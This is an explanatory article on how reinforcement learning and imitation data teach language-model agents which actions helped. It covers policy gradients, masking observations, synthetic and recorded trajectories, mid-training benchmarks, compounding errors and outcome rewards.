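# How language models learn which thoughts and actions helped: reward and credit assignment in agent training

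## Why predicting text gives no feedback on actions

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. Developers pretrain the model by running it over a vast collection of web pages, books and code and adjusting its parameters until it predicts each token well. Developers also use language models as agents, programs that work on a task by issuing commands, clicking through web pages or calling other software, reading the results, and continuing until the task is finished or the budget runs out.

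An agent's quality depends on the results of its actions, which pretraining doesn't measure. So developers train the model further, often with reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that preceded a high reward. An agent usually receives a single reward at the end of a task, after dozens of actions of mixed quality. Working out how much each action contributed is called credit assignment. Researchers disagree about how finely to divide the reward and where it should come from.

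### The next-token loss

For a text of $n$ tokens, pretraining minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $p_\theta(x_t \mid \ldots)$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A recorded token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the parameters to make the recorded token more probable, which makes the alternatives less probable in total because probabilities sum to one.

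The formula has no term for what the text led to. Suppose two people post the same advice in separate forum threads, to delete a lock file and reinstall. The advice works for a reader of one thread but wipes a week of settings for a reader of the other. The loss gives each word of the advice the same weight in both threads. If the second reader comes back to complain, the model also learns to predict the complaint, and after many such threads it may well associate the advice with trouble. But the complaint comes later in the text, so it cannot enter the loss on the advice. The model learns about consequences only as more text to predict, and training still pushes it towards a recorded action even when that action turned out badly.

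*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning on static data. Behaviour cloning, or imitation, trains a policy (a rule that gives each possible next output a probability) to reproduce recorded actions. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) gives the imitation loss for agents as $-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, where $a_i$ is an expert's action in situation $s_i$. If the action is the next token and the situation is the text so far, this is the pretraining loss.

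Predicting web text is less like cloning in substance. Cloning usually assumes an expert who acted in the same kind of environment the learner will face, while web text comes from everybody and mostly describes actions after the fact. Even a perfect set of expert records is incomplete, as *Agent Learning via Early Experience* points out, because the learner never sees what would have followed from actions the expert didn't take.

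### What ordinary text leaves out

Suppose a programmer spends an afternoon on a bug. She runs the test, reads the error, opens two files that turn out to be irrelevant, tries an edit, gets a different error, drops the idea, and finally finds the faulty function. She then publishes a four-line change with the message "fix off-by-one in parser". The published change leaves out her searches, the files she opened, the computer's output, the failed edit, and her reasons for trying it. Later readers also have no score for how good the fix was, unless a colleague's acceptance counts as one.

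*daVinci-Dev* (2026), which presents a method for training coding agents, applies this argument to pull requests, the proposed code changes that programmers submit for review on GitHub. The commit history shows which files changed, but not how the developer found them, what she read before editing, or how test results shaped her revisions. The paper adds that even when training data preserves the order of the work, it typically keeps only the successful final steps and omits earlier error messages and failed checks. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (2025) extends the point to unwritten thoughts, treating human text on the web as a compressed version of the thinking that produced it. This is a modelling assumption rather than a measurement, but it is plausible, since textbook proofs, for example, often omit steps that readers must reconstruct.

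Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023) gave the problem an earlier and more general name, the dataset gap, in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*. The gap is between the broad collections used in pretraining and the interactive data from which a program can learn to decide, which consists of situations, actions and rewards. For example, a film of somebody cooking generally has no labels for the actions that turn one frame into the next, and no labels that mark it as better or worse than another film. Unlike a robot's motor commands, which never appear in a film, shell commands are themselves text, so a complete log of a terminal session would contain its own action labels. But people rarely publish such logs. Yang and colleagues suggest recording people's keystrokes and mouse movements as they work, and adding the missing labels to existing material.

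*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that pretraining corpora usually contain "almost no agent interactions" and gives the company's own corpus as an example. *REDSearcher* (2026), a paper on search agents, likewise reports that pretraining provides plenty of knowledge but little experience with external environments. These claims deserve some weight because they come from people who assemble such data, but neither paper gives a count, and both propose a way to fill the gap they describe.

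Some text does describe or record sequences of actions. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) calls long, high-quality records of agents at work "extremely scarce", but finds many procedures in ordinary text, such as tutorials, instructions and multi-step worked solutions. Conversation transcripts record what each side said in order, so developers can train dialogue systems on them, but few include a judgment of how the conversation went. Code histories come closest to recording actions with feedback, because they contain real changes in order, sometimes with the issue that prompted them and the reviewers' objections.

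Even so, Singhal and colleagues found that pull requests don't include the environment's responses, and added logs from automated builds and tests as a separate source. They gathered 6.5 billion tokens of these logs, compared with 217 billion tokens of issues and pull requests. Those amounts depend on what they could collect and chose to keep, so the ratio is at best a rough sign of how rarely the computer's responses are recorded.

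The same gap appears in *Kimi-Dev* (2025), which turned pull requests into agent-like records by treating each commit message as a thought and each code change as an action. The pull requests contained no wrong turns to transcribe, so the developers had the simulated agent open irrelevant files and then inserted lines such as "I realize that I do not need to modify this file". The evidence is mixed on the separate question of whether a model trained on all this text lacks the knowledge of how to act, or has it and fails to use it.

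### Instruction and evaluation

The recorded next token is a form of instruction. It supplies the correct output, and it would be the same token whatever the model had been about to produce. A reward is an evaluation: it grades the output that the model did produce and leaves open what a better one would have been. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for their work on reinforcement learning, explain the difference in Communications of the ACM's *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. Their systems never receive the correct move for a situation. They learn, in Sutton's words, "In this situation, if you do this, it's bad." (Sutton also holds that language models have no way of telling true from false beyond what people have told them, which is a larger claim.)

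Suppose a coding agent has to choose a file to open. Instruction would give it the name of the right file, while evaluation would give it a 0 after it opened the wrong one, with three hundred others still untried. Instruction is often better when somebody has already done the task well and recorded every move, because it supplies a target for every token. A reward may be one number for an hour of work.

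Evaluation does not require an example to copy, so it can grade actions that no human ever took, including mistakes a model makes that a person would not. It can also rank an action above anything in the records. However, a learner that gets only grades has to search for good actions by trying them and having them graded. Some feedback falls between a grade and a correct answer. A compiler's error message, for example, gives information about what went wrong but does not supply the corrected code.

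### Thoughts, actions and observations

Grading actions requires a definition of an action, and *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives one that suits language models. At time $t$ the agent has a context $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, the sequence of everything it has observed and done, and it draws its next action $a_t$ from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. In a conventional agent the possible actions form a set $A$, such as the commands that a game accepts. *ReAct* enlarges this set to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is all of language. An output in $\mathcal{L}$ is called a thought. It doesn't change the environment or produce an observation; it only joins the context, where it can influence what the model writes next.

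A step is one cycle of thought, action and observation, and a trajectory is the full sequence of steps in one attempt at a task. In the outline from *daVinci-Dev*, a coding agent's actions are searching, reading, editing and running tests, and its observations are file contents, compiler errors and test results. The agent needs this loop because it starts with no information about which of perhaps thousands of files matter.

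Thoughts can affect how well an agent acts. In one household game, an agent that Yao and colleagues prompted to act without thoughts failed to register that there was no pepper shaker in a sink basin, and kept producing actions that made no sense. Thoughts also make credit harder to assign, because a thought has no direct effect to measure and can help only through the actions that follow it.

That game belongs to ALFWorld, a simulated environment in which an agent carries out household tasks by typing commands and reading descriptions of what it finds. WebShop is a simulated online store in which an agent searches and clicks through product pages to buy an item that fits a request. Researchers compare many credit methods on these two, partly because both are cheap to run thousands of times. (They were never beyond an untrained agent: Yao and colleagues got a model with frozen parameters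 to beat purpose-trained systems on both, by 34 and 10 percentage points, with one or two worked examples in the prompt.)

Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly lacked this loop. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model tuned on human preferences sees a prompt and writes one response, which ends the episode, so the reward applies only to that response. An agent acts many times in an environment that it sees only in part and that may react unpredictably, so training has to trace the reward back through all the steps that led to it.

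### The policy gradient

The usual way to learn from such rewards is the policy gradient. Write $\tau$ for a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ for its reward, and $h_t$ for everything in the context before the model's output $a_t$, which here covers the thought and the action of one step. The aim is to raise the average reward over the trajectories that the model itself produces, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R(\tau)]$. The probability of a trajectory is a product, which in simplified form, following Yang and colleagues, is

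$$p_\theta(\tau) = \mu(o_1) \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\, P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The factor $\mu$ is the chance of starting with a given task, $\pi_\theta$ is the model's share, and $P$ is the environment's. The gradient of the average reward equals the average of $R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\tau)$. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient removes every term that does not depend on $\theta$. The model's parameters have no influence on what a compiler prints in response to a given edit, so $\mu$ and $P$ drop out and only the model's own outputs remain:

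$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \hat{A}_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\right]$$

The model first makes some attempts. For each output, the training algorithm computes the change in the parameters that would make that output more probable. It applies that change if $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and the opposite change if $\hat{A}_t$ is negative, in proportion to the size of $\hat{A}_t$.

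In REINFORCE, the oldest version, $\hat{A}_t$ can be the reward of the whole attempt. The resulting gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Every output in a successful attempt is made more likely, including the bad ones, and with rewards of 0 and 1 a failed attempt has no effect. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward. This doesn't change the average gradient as long as the baseline doesn't depend on the output chosen. The probabilities of all possible outputs must sum to one, so pushing every output by the same amount, each as often as it occurs, cancels out.

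The natural baseline is the value. In the notation of Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey devoted to credit assignment, the value $V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$ is the expected reward from a given point onward, and $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,a]$ is the expected reward once the agent has also taken action $a$ there. The advantage is the difference:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

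If attempts from a certain point succeed 40 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of the time after a certain command, the command has an advantage of 0.3. Neither success rate can be observed directly, so the gradient formula uses $\hat{A}$, where the hat marks an estimate. Both rates also depend on the current policy. For example, opening an error trace helps little if the model cannot yet read one, but it helps more as the model gets better at the steps that follow.

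If $\hat{A}_t$ is fixed at 1 and the outputs come from the web instead of from the model, the formula becomes the gradient of the next-token loss used in pretraining, with its sign reversed. The sign differs because pretraining lowers a loss, while the policy gradient raises a reward. Reinforcement learning therefore changes only where the outputs come from and the value of $\hat{A}_t$. Much research concerns that value, and Zhang's survey includes 56 credit assignment methods for language models from January 2024 to July 2026.

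### Leaving observations out of the loss

The training program receives a trajectory as one long string of tokens in which the model's outputs alternate with the environment's replies. By the derivation above, the replies should contribute nothing. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes how the program runs the whole string through the model once, gets the probability at every position, and sums the logarithms only for the tokens the model wrote. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), in which the environment is a search engine, writes this rule into the objective as an indicator $I(y_t)$, equal to 1 for a token the model generated and 0 for a retrieved one. The replies stay in the context, so the model still reads them.

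Without this mask, a successful attempt would train the model to predict the search results as though it had chosen them. On a failed attempt the advantage is negative, so training would lower the probability the model assigns to an error message, even though the compiler did print it. *Selective Rollout* reports large spikes in the gradient when unmasked observations contain unexpected text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises building the mask segment by segment during the attempt, and halting the program if the mask and the token string differ in length or if there are no model-written tokens to train on.

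Training without the mask lowered scores moderately in the one direct comparison available here. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a small search agent, built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, with and without the mask. The average score across seven question-answering benchmarks was 36.07 with it and 34.53 without. Scores fell by roughly two to three points on five benchmarks and did not change on the two where the agent was weakest. This result comes from a single small model, and the paper also describes the unmasked training as unstable, which a final score can understate.

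For imitation, it is less clear whether to train on tool responses as well as the agent's own turns. Singhal and colleagues found that including the responses hurt later results, so they mask them out of the loss. Yao and colleagues fine-tuned smaller models on 3,000 correct trajectories, training them to reproduce the observations too, and still got better results than with the other formats they tried. Pretraining typically applies no mask, so the next-token loss treats a command and the computer's reply the same way. Predicting the reply can teach a model about the environment if training is set up for that purpose, but it doesn't measure whether the command was a good idea.

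### Four attempts at one failing test

The policy gradient is easy to apply to a single action, but agents take many. According to Zhang, agent trajectories typically run from 10 to over 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up the average attempt took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If the whole attempt shares one score, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

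The same difficulty arises in a much smaller case, where an agent has to fix a failing test. Four attempts, A to D, start from the same state S1, in which the agent has read the test. A, B and C first take exactly the same action, opening the error trace, so they reach the same state S2. D instead edits a file based on a guess.

| Attempt | Action from S1 | State reached | Action from S2 | Test | Reward |
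|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | opens the error trace | S2 | edits the right function | passes | 1 |
| B | opens the error trace | S2 | edits the right function | passes | 1 |
| C | opens the error trace | S2 | edits the wrong file | fails | 0 |
| D | edits a file by guesswork | none | none | fails | 0 |

If someone had added the four logs to a pretraining corpus, the next-token loss would have treated them alike, making D's guess more probable along with A's repair. Rewards allow training to treat them differently. Most people would agree that the edits in A and B should become more likely, and C's edit and D's guess less likely. C's first action is harder to judge because C scored 0, but A and B took exactly the same action and passed. The action could receive the penalty from C, the credit from A and B, or something in between.

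## Recorded, reconstructed and synthetic behaviour as training data

A developer could train on these four attempts without dividing credit among their actions. She picks the attempts worth copying, A and B, and trains the model to reproduce them. Both begin by opening the error trace, so the model becomes more likely to do that, and she doesn't have to decide how much the same action helped in C. Many developers treat the whole problem this way, as a shortage of the right text. If the web holds few records of agents at work, they collect or generate more and keep training the model to predict the next token.

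For an agent that thinks before it acts, the imitation loss has two parts. Write $z_t$ for the thought at step $t$, $a_t$ for the action alone, and $h_t$ for everything in the context before the thought. Over a dataset $D$ of trajectories, training minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{\tau \in D} \sum_t \left[\log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid h_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, z_t)\right]$$

The first term trains the model to produce the recorded thought, and the second trains it to produce the recorded action given that thought. The loss leaves out the observations. A thought often has many more tokens than the command that follows it, so thoughts can account for much of the training.

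### Logging people at work

The most direct way to get such data is to record people using computers. In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' machines that captured mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) describes internal memos, seen by Reuters, about the programme, which is called the Model Capability Initiative. Meta wanted to improve its models at tasks they did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts.

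A log like this contains actions in the right order and whatever observations the snapshots captured. It contains no thoughts and no score, so a model trained to imitate it copies an employee's wrong clicks along with the right ones.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a further aim in a separate memo. Agents would do most of the work while employees directed and reviewed it, and the agents would "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". He didn't explain how the training would work. A record of an intervention is probably more useful for training than the same amount of data on ordinary clicks, because it marks an action as wrong and gives a person's correction, in a situation that the agent's own actions had led to.

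After a petition about the programme gathered more than 1,500 signatures, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption, according to a BBC report relayed by Toohey (2026) in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. Later in June, Meta paused the whole programme because everyone at the company had been able to see sensitive data from it, according to Washenko (2026) in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. It was still suspended on 15 September, when Business Standard published *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Privacy is especially hard to protect in this kind of data, because a log detailed enough to imitate also contains whatever else the employee typed. Legal experts cited in The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents* say such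 recording would probably break data protection law in Europe.

### Inferring the missing actions

Far more material shows people doing things without a log of their actions. Video PreTraining (OpenAI, 2022) inferred the missing actions in videos of the computer game Minecraft. Contractors played for about 2,000 hours while software logged their keys and mouse. OpenAI used these logs to train an inverse dynamics model, which takes the frames before and after each moment in a video and predicts which key the player pressed. This is much easier than deciding what to press, because the later frames show the result. If the inventory opens in the next frame, for example, the player pressed the key that opens it. OpenAI then ran this model over about 70,000 hours of unlabelled video from the web and trained a policy to imitate the inferred actions.

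Newer pipelines attempt something similar with written tutorials. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes how engineers at the Chinese company Meituan picked out passages that describe multi-step procedures, defined software functions to carry out the steps, and turned the text into conversations in which an agent calls the functions for a user. A tutorial on moving a website to a new host might become calls that back up the files, open an account and change the site's address record. The engineers then made some of these conversations harder by hiding some of the information a call needs, so the agent has to make more calls to find it.

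In *MidTool*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to 10.8 billion tokens of web pages, PDFs and code. They had a large Qwen model grade each document and note which tools it described, what arguments those tools took, and whether a reader could infer what they would return. For the better documents, the same model wrote exercises in choosing a tool or filling in its arguments, and at most one longer trajectory per document. This produced 7.7 billion tokens of new text.

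Tutorials are a weaker basis for inferring actions than video. The Minecraft player did press some key, and researchers can use the contractors' logs to measure how often the inverse dynamics model guesses it correctly. A function that a model has derived from a tutorial may never have existed, and a model may also have made up the function's reply. The resulting trajectory is a plausible procedure that nobody has carried out.

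### Copying a stronger model

A third source is a more capable model. Developers write tasks with answers that a program or another model can check, let the strong model attempt them, discard the failures, and train a smaller model on the rest. For its search agent, *REDSearcher* kept only trajectories that ended in the correct answer. It also dropped those with many failed tool calls or more than 128,000 tokens, and kept only one trajectory per question for variety.

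When a model trains on its own attempts, one round of filtering them by outcome is REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline. Training on a stronger model's attempts can teach a smaller model actions it would almost never have tried.

*JudgeMix* (Hsieh, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, compared training a model on its own successes with training it on a stronger model's. The test was AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent runs errands across simulated phone apps. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters solved 25.2 per cent of the standard test tasks before training, 52.4 per cent after training on its own successes, and 77.4 per cent after training on those of GLM-5.1, a much stronger model. A Qwen model with 2 billion parameters began at 0.1 per cent, so it had practically no successes of its own to learn from, but it reached 32.1 per cent by training on GLM-5.1's.

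A correct final answer doesn't guarantee that every step was sensible. An agent can delete a file by mistake, restore it, and still pass the test. Meituan's engineers therefore removed low-quality turns, such as failed tool calls, from the loss but left them in the context, so the model can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them. In coding trajectories, they also cut redundant or speculative actions. This filtering is a crude form of credit assignment that uses rules instead of estimating how much each action helped.

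The outcome filter seems to matter most when the model producing the attempts is weak. Hsieh and colleagues repeated their experiment without the filter. When the 9-billion-parameter model learned by copying GLM-5.1, its score barely changed on the standard tasks (77.4 with the filter, 77.9 without) but fell from 65.0 to 60.7 on tasks with unfamiliar apps. When it learned from its own attempts, after a judge model had removed the bad steps, dropping the filter lowered its score by about ten points on both sets of tasks. The difference is probably because GLM-5.1 fails less often, so the filter has fewer failed attempts to remove.

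Some tasks have no checkable answer. *ASTRA* (2026), a pipeline from the Chinese property company Beike, scores trajectories without human labels by taking the plain average of seven measures, including whether the agent understood the request, whether its tool calls succeeded, and whether its final answer was good. This is very different from filtering by outcome, since a trajectory with a worthless final answer and full marks on the other six measures would still score 0.86. Where a tool exists only as documentation, a model simulates it, and the simulated calls fail 20 per cent of the time so that the agent encounters errors.

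### Agentic mid-training

Developers can use data from the sources described so far in a short final stage of fine-tuning, or earlier and on a much larger scale in mid-training. Mid-training is next-token training between general pretraining and the final tuning stages. Meituan's engineers wanted agent data in mid-training because they had found large-scale reinforcement learning inefficient and often unstable on a model with no practice in basic agent behaviour.

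The model has 560 billion parameters, of which about 27 billion are active for any one token. Mid-training used 500 billion tokens in contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and another 40 billion in contexts of 256,000. Part of the agent data in mid-training consisted of trajectories from tutorials. For another part, the engineers wrote small Python programs to act as tools and mapped which tools needed another's output. They sampled a chain of calls from this map, then worked backwards to a user's request that the chain would satisfy. They confirmed that the chain worked by running the code and inspecting the final state of the database, so the tools' replies in this part of the data came from a program.

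To test the new recipe, they compared its pass@k with that of their old one on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. It suits a model that still has reinforcement learning ahead of it, because a task the model never solves in any of its attempts gives that training no success to reinforce. The new recipe had the higher pass@k. (Whether later reinforcement learning can add abilities that are missing at this stage is a separate dispute.)

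*REDSearcher* divides mid-training into two stages. In the first, with contexts of 32,000 tokens, the model practises two skills in isolation: finding the facts relevant to a query among distracting documents, and splitting a vague question into goals to pursue now and goals to leave for later. This stage needs no environment and few resources. In the second stage, with contexts of 128,000 tokens, the model trains on complete loops of tool calls and replies. A language model simulates the tools in the shorter loops, while the long searches run against a local copy of Wikipedia and other web pages.

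The developers fine-tuned a model after each addition and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. The average was 42.8 without mid-training, 43.2 after adding practice in finding facts, 44.8 after adding planning, and 47.4 after adding tool use and long searches. The last addition produced more than half the gain, in large part by raising the score on a Chinese-language search benchmark by 8.9 points. The score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, fell from 32.3 to 31.3. Reinforcement learning afterwards raised the average to 51.3.

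Jiang and colleagues provide the most detailed test. Their corpus of 20.3 billion tokens contains documents, exercises drawn from those documents, and 1.8 billion tokens of agent trajectories. OpenAI's GPT-5 models generated many of the trajectories, based on the definitions of real tools. Jiang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on different parts of the corpus, then fine-tuned each version in the same way. BFCL tests whether function calls are correct, and MCP-Universe contains tasks that use real online tools. All scores run from 0 to 100.

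| Mid-training data | BFCL | τ²-Bench, pass@1 | τ²-Bench, pass@4 | MCP-Universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7 | 8.5 | 20.5 | 13.2 |
| General mixture of similar size | 43.1 | 7.4 | 21.2 | 5.4 |
| Documents only | 42.3 | 7.3 | 21.9 | 12.2 |
| Documents and agent trajectories | 47.6 | 4.2 | 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Documents and exercises drawn from them | 44.7 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 8.5 |
| Whole corpus | 50.3 | 12.2 | 28.1 | 18.7 |

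The whole corpus gave the best result on every measure, but adding trajectories alone made the model better at writing function calls and worse at completing tasks. On MCP-Universe, the model scored lower with either addition alone than with no mid-training. These results suggest that more records of behaviour do not always help, though each version was a single training run on a small model.

Most of the gain also depended on text that stronger models wrote, since documents alone added 2.6 points on BFCL and slightly lowered pass@1 on τ²-Bench. To that extent, mid-training is another way of copying a stronger model. Some of the gains are also small in absolute terms. The published pass rates on MCP-Universe are consistent with the model fully solving 3 of 179 tasks without mid-training and 9 with it.

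Mid-training seemed to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. After mid-training, reinforcement learning in 526 synthetic environments raised the BFCL score from 50.3 to 54.2, but without mid-training it barely changed the score (39.7 before, 39.5 after). For a model with 8 billion parameters, the score rose from 51.1 to 55.1 with mid-training and fell from 47.6 to 45.8 without it. Every version of both models scored zero on web search.

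### Thoughts written afterwards

Keystroke logs and code histories contain few thoughts, so developers often have a language model add them. The model receives the situation and the action that followed, and writes a thought that would lead from one to the other. *Kimi-Dev* uses a simple version of this method, taking the programmer's own commit messages as the thoughts. Meituan's engineers generated several alternatives for each action in a trajectory, then had a model write the reasoning for selecting the most appropriate one.

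Many thoughts can fit one action. At best, the writing model draws a thought from

$$p(z \mid h, a) \propto p(z \mid h)\, p(a \mid h, z)$$

which favours thoughts that are likely in the situation and likely to lead to the action. A perfect draw from this distribution is a thought that somebody might have had, and the person at the keyboard may have had a different one.

The difference between the original thought and the reconstructed one matters when the model is given a new task. Suppose a programmer opens a configuration file because it appears in the error message, but the reconstructed thought is that configuration files are a common source of errors. Both thoughts lead to the same file in this task, but if a different file appears in the next error message, a model trained on the reconstructed thought would still open the configuration file.

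If the model writing the thoughts has seen the end of the trajectory, it may also use hindsight, for example by writing that the fault is probably in the parser when nothing in the context so far suggests it. Such thoughts would teach the model being trained to state hunches with confidence.

One reply is that a training thought only has to be useful, even if it doesn't match what the programmer was thinking. Developers can check that the thought uses only information available at that step and that it makes the recorded action more probable. Those checks would catch the premature remark about the parser but would probably miss the thought about configuration files. A stronger model that writes each thought before acting avoids hindsight because it doesn't yet know how the attempt will end. This gives generated trajectories a practical advantage over human logs, although writing the thought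 first doesn't prove that it caused the action.

### Errors that compound

Imitation trains a model on situations that the expert reached. In use, the model acts in situations that its own earlier actions produced, and a small mistake can lead to one that the expert records don't cover. If each step has an independent chance $\varepsilon$ of a fatal error, an attempt of $T$ steps succeeds with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. With a 1 per cent chance per step, a 100-step attempt succeeds about 37 per cent of the time.

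Errors that are not fatal can also accumulate. Suppose a model performing a task of $T$ steps errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in familiar situations, and gets every step after its first error wrong. If $\varepsilon T$ is small, the first error is about equally likely to fall at any step, so it spoils half the task on average, and the expected number of wrong steps is roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the expected number of errors. For a model that recovers immediately, the expected number is only $\varepsilon T$, which doubles when the length does.

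Defenders of imitation can answer that most errors are not fatal. An agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it and open another. If it repaired four out of five errors, the rate of fatal errors would fall from 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent per step, and it would complete a 100-step task 82 per cent of the time. So the training data should include recoveries from errors, which perfect demonstrations leave out.

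In DAgger, a method that Stéphane Ross and colleagues published in 2011, the learner takes some or all of the steps, the expert supplies the action it would have taken in each resulting situation, and the learner trains on the expert's answers. In Hsieh and colleagues' version, a judge model checks each action that the small model proposes, and the expert steps in only when the judge rejects one. They also let some rejected actions run and recorded how the expert would recover.

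For the 2-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, plain copying scored 32.1, a simplified one-round DAgger 35.6, and the judged version 40.9. Without the recorded recoveries, the judged version scored 33.4, so most of its advantage over plain copying came from them. The 9-billion-parameter model improved only from 77.4 to 78.7 on the same tasks, but from 17.8 to 28.5 on AutomationBench, a harder benchmark of office workflows. The harm from compounding error therefore seems to depend heavily on how hard the task is for the model. The remedy also requires separate data for each model and an expert available to supply answers.

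### Actions mistaken for evidence

Another objection would hold even if the model imitated its expert perfectly. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), a DeepMind paper, shows that a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the task. In one example, a prize is in box $\Theta$, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and a frog is in the other box. Experts who know $\Theta$ always open the right box, and a model learns from records that leave $\Theta$ out. In those records, half the experts open box 1 and half open box 2, and all of them find the prize.

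The model predicts experts correctly. Before the expert moves, each box has a probability of ½. Once the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, which is right, because the expert knew. Now the model has to choose for itself. It picks box 1 at random, and then applies the same rule to its own choice:

$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid A = 1) = 1$$

It is now certain to get a prize, as it would have been after picking box 2. It gets the frog half the time.

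The remedy is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $do(a)$. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the distinction with a lawn sprinkler. If somebody observes that a sprinkler ran for ten minutes, that is a clue to the season, because people water more at some times of year. If she sets it to ten minutes herself, she learns nothing about the season. In the same way, an action chosen without knowledge of $\Theta$ carries no information about $\Theta$:

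$$P(\Theta = 1 \mid do(A = 1)) = P(\Theta = 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The predicted chance of a prize is then ½, which is correct. The model can still learn from what it finds in the box.

Over many steps the mistake reinforces itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a choice among five slot machines, one of which pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert chooses the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A model that has learned the expert's behaviour starts by giving each machine a 0.2 probability of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 and wins nothing. If it counts its own pick as evidence, its probability for machine 3 rises to 0.6 and then falls to 0.33, so it is more confident in the machine after losing on it. If it treats the pick as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. In the published runs of twenty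 rounds, two of the three models that counted their own picks as evidence settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three that treated them as interventions settled mostly on the best one.

A developer can build the remedy into training when the expert is available. The model chooses its own action and continues from there, but the developer computes the loss on the action that the expert, who knows the hidden facts, would have taken. This procedure resembles DAgger but is used for a different reason. A more powerful model with more data would reduce the need for DAgger's corrections, whereas this bias remains however well the model fits the data.

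Recordings alone are not enough, because a recording cannot show what happens next if the model chooses a different action from the recorded one. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a task with a different hidden answer. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem. They also warned that training a model on its own output as ordinary text will confirm its delusions. Filtering by outcome should help with this, because it adds information from outside the model.

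The problem disappears if the learner can see everything relevant that the expert knew, and it shrinks if the learner's observations soon reveal what it was missing. For example, a coding agent that opens the wrong file usually discovers the mistake when it reads the file. The paper offers an argument and small simulations, so it doesn't show how often large agents are misled this way.

The risk should also depend on where the data comes from. An employee may go straight to the faulty file because a colleague mentioned it at lunch, and a log of her clicks would not include that conversation. Similarly, when a pipeline samples a chain of tool calls first and writes the request afterwards, the chain may include calls that nothing in the request suggests. A stronger model working from the same context as the learner has no such hidden knowledge.

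## Rewarding only the final outcome

A model that learns from its own attempts avoids some of these problems. It practises in the situations that its own actions lead to, and it doesn't have to interpret the actions of an expert who knows things it can't see. But it needs a score for each attempt. In the simplest setup, a verifier checks only how the attempt ended and returns an outcome reward, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. The verifier may be a program, another model or a person. The training algorithm then applies that one number to everything the model wrote during the attempt.

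### The case for a single score

The score measures what the developer wants, such as whether the tests pass after a bug fix, rather than whether the agent's wording matches a programmer's. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, describes this in terms of signal and noise. Next-token training supplies information at every token, but most of it concerns details that don't affect success, while a reward supplies far less information, all of it about the task.

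The essay offers two observations in support but cites no experiments for either. The first is that reinforcement learning can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates, and the second is that it works better than repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successes. The second is weaker support than it seems, because fine-tuning on successes is itself a simple policy gradient method. Reinforcement learning's advantage may come from the failures, which a baseline turns into examples to avoid, and from sampling new attempts after each update.

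With outcome reward, developers also don't have to decide in advance which steps matter, such as whether an agent should read an error trace before editing. If reading the trace helps, it will appear more often in successful attempts, and training will make it more common. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* gives a similar reason for relying mainly on outcomes and relaxing penalties on long trajectories, which is to let effective strategies emerge without prescribing them.

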